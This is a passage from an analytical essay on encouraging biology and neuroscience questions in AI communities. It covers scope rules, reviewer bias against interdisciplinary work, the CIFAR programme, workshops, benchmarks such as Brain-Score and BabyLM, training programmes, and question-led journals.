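The tag counts support the first step, that AI Stack Exchange has few questions labelled as biological. Almost the only evidence for the second, that biologists stay away, is one unanswered request for cognitive scientists, which could just be bad luck. Nobody seems to have measured whether biological questions on the site get worse answers than others. The last step, that askers go elsewhere, fits poorly with the specialist site's own shortage of questions, unless they turned to forums like LessWrong, asked colleagues, or gave up.

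Research on Stack Overflow offers indirect evidence for this loop. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) separated the site's users into consumers, who came mainly to ask, and producers, who came mainly to answer. After ChatGPT appeared, consumers asked less and producers answered substantially less. But producers could also have left for other reasons, such as feeling that chatbots had made their efforts pointless.

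A simpler explanation is that few people have biological questions about AI in the first place. The loop and a lack of interest would look almost the same on a question site, because neither produces a post. Chatbots make the two even harder to distinguish. Someone who asks a chatbot whether real neurons could carry out backpropagation may well get a good answer, but no biologist will see the question, and no one counting questions will know it was asked.

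## Ways to make room for biological questions

A general AI community that wants more biological questions can change its rules, fund a small group, run a contest, train people in both fields, or publish a journal around open questions. People have tried all of these, but few recorded what happened afterwards. The best data are instead on how reviewers judge work that crosses fields.

### Deciding which questions belong

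The easiest measure is a clear rule about scope. A workable rule would allow a biological question if its answer matters to someone who builds or studies AI and depends on facts about animals or nervous systems. Here is how the rule applies to four sample questions.

| Question | Does it belong? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do brains use backpropagation? | Yes | The answer affects which learning rules are worth trying in AI |
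| Which drug improves memory? | No | The answer would be the same if AI did not exist |
| How do ants find the shorter path? | Only with a link to an algorithm | It becomes an AI question if the asker wants to know which part of the ants' behaviour an ant algorithm needs |
| Do AI systems need sleep? | Not yet | Nobody could tell what would count as an answer |

The backpropagation question would also suit a neuroscience site, but that is no reason to close it. Answers there would probably focus more on synapses and less on what the algorithm requires. An AI community has nothing to add to the drug question, though it may look relevant because both fields use the word "memory".

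The sleep question is a vague analogy, and the asker can repair it with the three questions that Chance and colleagues use to compare the two fields: what something does, how it works, and what it is made of. Sleep does several things, so the asker has to pick one, such as protecting old memories. One proposed mechanism is replay, and its counterpart in a neural network is training on stored examples. The question then becomes:

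> A network learns ten tasks in turn, and each time it learns a new one, it also replays 1,000 stored examples of the old tasks. Does it forget less if it replays them all in one session after training on the new task, or if it mixes them into that training?

Anyone with a modest computer could test this. The new wording also gives a biologist something to correct, which the original did not. A biologist could point out that rats replay their routes during short pauses while awake, so the experiment needs a third version with many brief sessions.

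Rewriting takes a moderator several minutes per question, and some askers will leave instead of trying again. A scope rule alone may not attract many questions either, as with swarm intelligence on AI Stack Exchange. A tag might do more, because an expert can follow it and ignore the rest of the site. This could weaken the loop in which experts leave because questions in their subject are rare, though nobody seems to have tested it.

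### How reviewers treat work that crosses fields

Conferences and funders set their scope largely through reviewers. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals that researchers sent to an Australian government grant scheme over five years, including the rejected ones. Applicants had chosen from 1,238 research fields and given each chosen field a percentage. Bromham and colleagues turned these choices into a score, D, with a formula that ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. A proposal in a single field scores 0, and an even split between very distant fields scores close to 1. The chance of funding followed

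p = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403D))

which gives 20.5% when D is 0, 17.4% when it is 0.5, and 14.7% when it is 1. The most interdisciplinary proposals were therefore more than a quarter less likely to get money than those in one field. The pattern appeared in nearly every discipline.

This doesn't prove that the reviewers were unfair. Bromham and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may understand only half of a mixed proposal, but they also suggest that researchers need time to develop a shared language and that mixed proposals may be worse on average.

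Later work found that a paper's chance of acceptance depends on how it mixes fields. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, studied 128,950 papers submitted to 62 journals of a physics publisher. They separately measured how far each paper mixed fields in its topic, using the title and abstract, and in its references. An increase of one standard deviation in topic mixing went with a 1.2-point lower chance of acceptance, while the same increase in reference mixing went with a 0.9-point higher chance. Papers that mixed fields heavily in both were not penalized, and neither kind of mixing was penalized at journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary.

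This suggests an easy rule for AI conferences, that anyone who compares a system with the brain should cite the neuroscience behind the comparison. But the effects are small, and the study can't show that citing more widely gets papers accepted, because careful researchers may both read more widely and write better papers.

Xiang and colleagues also describe a study by Seeber and colleagues, in which the penalty was weaker for research proposals that were not judged by a single-discipline panel. A conference could apply this by giving each biological paper one reviewer from AI and one from neuroscience. The main difficulty would be finding neuroscientists with time to review for a conference outside their field.

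The outlook is better for people who persist. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) used records of 44,419 British grants to pair researchers funded by at least two research councils with similar researchers funded by only one. In 958 pairs, those funded by more than one council published about as many papers but received fewer citations within five years. In a second comparison of 709 pairs, they went on to win more and larger grants.

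Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals, so their result is compatible with the Australian one. People with a record at two councils also have two places to apply, which could explain some of their advantage. Everyone in the study had already won grants. A doctoral student with three years to produce results would see the low citations long before any reward.

### Small groups with long-term support

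The most famous attempt to protect brain-related AI research began in 2004, when Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to support a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They proposed to work out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Hinton led the programme for its first ten years. CIFAR lists neuroscientists, biologists, psychologists, physicists, computer scientists and engineers among the programme's members.

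A programme like this lets a chosen group keep meeting for years, even if some of their papers don't raise a test score. The programme also trained newcomers. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 students, and more than 2,700 people have now attended. Three members, Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning.

These extraordinary results are weaker evidence for protecting biology than they seem. They come from CIFAR's own account, and nobody can say what the same people would have done without the programme. Hinton and LeCun had worked on neural networks since the 1980s. The programme also protected research on neural networks, which most AI researchers had given up on, more than the study of brains. In 1992 Hinton predicted that research on artificial networks would "converge on the methods discovered by evolution", but the members' best-known successes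 came from backpropagation, large datasets and fast chips. The summer school was once named after the programme and is now called the Deep Learning + Reinforcement Learning Summer School, which suggests that its students' interests moved the same way.

Support on this scale is also slow to produce results. CIFAR first backed Hinton in 1987, 25 years before deep networks won the image-recognition contest that made them popular.

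Researchers from different disciplines may not understand each other even when they work together. The Transmitter's *Neural networks* page describes one interdisciplinary team that used a technique from brain research to analyse its own lab meetings and identify the roles people played. The team reported that communication improved afterwards, but this is only one team's account of itself.

A workshop costs much less. In January 2026 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted a one-day meeting on neuroscience and AI at its conference in Singapore. AAAI's *Neuro for AI & AI for Neuro* page describes the meeting as the first in the series and gives equal weight to brain-inspired algorithms and AI tools for neuroscientists. One speaker, Mitya Chklovskii, presented an alternative to the standard artificial neuron. His version learns from short stretches of its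 input without backpropagation, and three layers of these units reproduced key steps in how a fruit fly sees motion.

Abbasi-Asl, Ali and colleagues, in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference*, write that the closing panel disagreed about whether neuroscience now contributes anything meaningful to AI. They did agree on the need for clearer tests of whether a model explains how the brain works or merely correlates with it.

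The *Neuro for AI & AI for Neuro* workshop published formal proceedings (PMLR, 2026), unlike the NeuroAI workshop at NeurIPS in 2024. The proceedings list 19 papers. Judging by their titles, at least seven use computational methods to analyse brain scans, recordings or circuits. This is useful neuroscience, but it doesn't address a biological question about AI.

Holding a workshop doesn't guarantee that many people will take part. A workshop at the same conference on brain-inspired hardware and spiking networks received eight submissions and accepted four, while one on AI agents in finance received 57. The organisers wrote these accounts themselves, and they reported the numbers of speakers and papers but not whether anyone did anything differently afterwards. If the brain workshop becomes a series, its organisers could at least check who came back and whether people from different fields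 began to publish together.

### Contests and benchmarks that both fields can enter

A shared task gives neuroscientists and engineers the same problem and the same measure of success, so they can compare ideas without first agreeing on terms.

Brain-Score, an online platform, ranks AI models by how closely they resemble brains. In a typical test, researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and to a model. For each recorded neuron, they find the weighted sum of the model's units that best matches its responses, then check how well that sum predicts the neuron's responses to new pictures. They correct for noise, because a neuron's response to the same picture varies. If the prediction has a correlation of 0.4 with the neuron's responses, and a perfect model could reach only 0.8, the corrected score is 0.5. The platform now has over 100 tests, some based on behaviour.

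Abbasi-Asl and colleagues report that models that perform their tasks better tend to match the brain better. This is less true of the best image classifiers. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues found that as the newest networks became more accurate, they became worse at predicting the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys.

The main criticism of Brain-Score is that a model can predict a neuron's response for the wrong reason. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this argument in 2022. In ordinary photographs, bear-shaped things usually have fur. A model that recognises fur could predict the response of a neuron that responds to the shape of a bear, and the score would not show that the model had used fur instead of shape. The AAAI panel's request for better tests concerned the same problem.

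Comparisons of this kind have nevertheless helped engineers at least once. Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues noticed that networks more closely resembling the primary visual cortex were also harder to fool, and then built their simulated visual cortex.

The BabyLM challenge concerns how much data language models need. The Transmitter describes it as training models on about as many words as a child hears by age 13. Entrants get at most 100 million words, and the tests include choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. The first contest, in 2023, attracted more than 30 entries. Many imitated childhood by presenting simple text before difficult text, but this mostly failed. The winners used an improved transformer instead. In 2024, no entry that learned from both pictures and words beat the organisers' baseline models.

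Critics can fairly object that BabyLM limits the wrong thing. The early rules restricted the number of words but not how many times a model could train on them, and in 2024 entries that used more computation tended to score higher. From 2025 the organisers allowed no more than ten passes through the text. A child also hears speech from people who respond, which a text file can't reproduce. Even so, unlike most of the other measures, BabyLM has produced evidence against a popular idea about how to make AI learn more like a child.

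The computational neuroscientist Nicolas Rougier launched the 1,000-neuron challenge in July 2025. Entrants design a network of no more than 1,000 artificial neurons that steers a simulated robot through a small maze to a source of energy. Rougier, in *braincraft*, sets out the rules. Each unit updates its state x by

x ← (1 − λ)x + λf(input)

where λ is a leak rate and the input comes from the robot's sensors and the other units. With λ at 0.1, a unit keeps 90% of its previous state, which gives it a fading memory. Training can last at most 100 seconds. The score is the average distance the robot travels in ten runs before its energy runs out. A robot that never found food and never hit a wall would cover 10 units.

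The best entry in the first task covered 14.7 units, close to the 15.0 of Rougier's own reference run. According to Stafford's *The 1,000 neuron challenge*, the winner used 22 neurons with weights its designers had set by hand, so it involved no learning. Third place went to a genetic algorithm that blindly circled the maze. By March 2026, only Rougier had a result listed for the second task. The third task had a flaw that let a robot do very well by following the outer wall, without making the decision Rougier wanted to study. One person had submitted all nine of that task's outside entries.

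Mark Humphries, a neuroscientist at the University of Nottingham, told Stafford that the contest's score has no clear connection with its scientific goal. Travelling far in a maze doesn't necessarily reveal anything about brains, just as the algorithms robots use to locate themselves on a map reveal little about the hippocampus. Humphries thinks that successful contests are easy to enter, repeat over several years and have a target worth reaching for its own sake. His example of a good contest in neuroscience is one from 2018, in which entrants tried to recover the timing of neurons' spikes from slow, indirect recordings.

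BabyLM meets this standard best of the three. The 1,000-neuron challenge may still be worth continuing with better tasks, because it takes few resources to run and entrants need only a laptop. Its results so far give little support to Rougier's hope of combining separate models of brain areas into one working whole.

### Training people in both fields

*NeuroAI and Beyond* argues that progress needs a new generation of researchers who know both neuroscience and engineering. Fontaine's studies of neuroscience journals give this some indirect support, since people who had moved into the field from technical subjects wrote a large share of the journals' AI papers.

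Neuromatch Academy is the largest attempt to train such people outside universities. It runs live online courses every July. Students work in groups of about 16 with a teaching assistant and complete a research project together (Roberts, 2026, *Neuromatch Academy*). The courses cover computational neuroscience, deep learning and, more recently, NeuroAI, the study of principles that help both brains and machines generalise from what they have learned.

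Neuromatch requires NeuroAI students to have taken its other two courses or the equivalent. In 2026 the deep learning course overlapped with NeuroAI, so a beginner would need at least two summers. These prerequisites probably keep the teaching at a high level, but they also mean the course mostly reaches people who have already decided to learn both fields.

Neuromatch's *Our Impact* page reports 13,217 students from 137 countries since 2020, including those on a fourth course, on climate science. It also reports 1,262 paid teaching assistants, about one for every ten students, whose pay makes up much of the cost. Participants in a follow-on research programme have published 35 short papers. These figures show that many people want the training, but not whether graduates later ask different questions or bring biology into AI. A better test would follow applicants who narrowly won or missed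 a place and compare their work five years later.

INCF's *Bridging the Neuro-AI Chasm* (2026) summarises a proposal for teaching neuroscientists to evaluate the output of AI tools, with five principles such as learning through real scientific problems. The proposal is a sensible way to prevent bad neuroscience, but it would do little to bring biological questions into AI communities, and its supporters have not yet reported any results.

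### Journals organised around questions

Most journals are defined by discipline, so a paper on dendrites and language models may look out of place in all of them. A journal could instead publish the question first. *Research Directions: Bioelectronics*, a Cambridge University Press journal, invites researchers to submit results, analyses and preprints that help answer a stated question. The editors close the question when they agree that enough work has appeared. In principle, reviewers can then judge a paper by whether it helps answer the question, regardless of which department it came from.

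Deca, Barry and Chakrabarty (2024), in *Can we accurately bridge neurobiology to brain-inspired AGI*, posted a question of this kind about artificial general intelligence. It has the same fault as "Do AI systems need sleep?" on a much larger scale. Its six sub-questions range from the physiology of neurons to medical regulators' approval of brain implants. No set of findings could settle them all, so the editors would have trouble knowing when to close the question.

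One of the sub-questions is much better: which models of the brain have experimental support and also improve the speed, energy use or accuracy of machine learning? Each candidate could pass or fail, and ablations like those on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model would count as evidence. A journal that started from questions of that size might work well, but no published figures show whether question-led journals attract better or more varied papers than ordinary ones.

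### The case against special treatment

Some biological questions may get better answers outside general AI sites, where most of the people voting on an answer about synapses are not neuroscientists, so a confident mistake can get more votes than a careful reply. Specialist meetings have the right audience, and their organisers increasingly want these questions. Cosyne has advertised a workshop on how sleep, neuromodulators and biologically plausible learning rules could improve AI. Nearly 2,000 people attended a two-day NeuroAI workshop in 2024, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI*. The finding that interdisciplinary journals don't penalise papers that mix disciplines also suggests that the choice of venue matters.

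However, specialist venues mostly reach people who are already interested. An engineer who has never heard that dendrites compute will not go to Cosyne to learn this, but might notice a good question about dendrites on an AI site.

The objection about quality is harder to answer. More room for biology means more loose comparisons with the brain, and even careful institutions make them. In *Trading Secrets*, an article for the US National Academies about their 2024 workshop on neuroscience and AI, Childers (2025) says that reinforcement learning derives from dopamine pathways in the brain, but reinforcement learning algorithms came before the research linking them to dopamine. Swarm research shows that loose biological comparisons can become common when journals reward naming an algorithm after a new animal more than developing a new method.

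A community could require anyone who asks a question based on a biological analogy to name the biological fact, the part of the AI system it applies to, and a result that would show the comparison to be wrong. This rule would have stopped most of the weak analogies in AI's history and very few of the strong ones. But it would also discourage beginners, who often start with only an analogy.

Special funding may be unnecessary as well. Park, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact*, report that interdisciplinary work funded by disciplinary grants has wide influence. Making room for biological questions also leaves less room for other subjects, since a workshop slot that attracts eight submissions could have gone to a subject that would attract fifty.

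These objections apply more to measures that try to create interest where there is little than to fixes to a community's own procedures. A reviewer who understands only half of a paper is a problem regardless of what biology has to offer AI. Changes to reviewing are also easy to test. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently judge the same sample of papers to see how often they agreed. A conference could similarly add a neuroscientist to the reviewers of a randomly chosen half of its biological submissions, then compare the decisions, the quality of the reviews and what became of the papers in each half.
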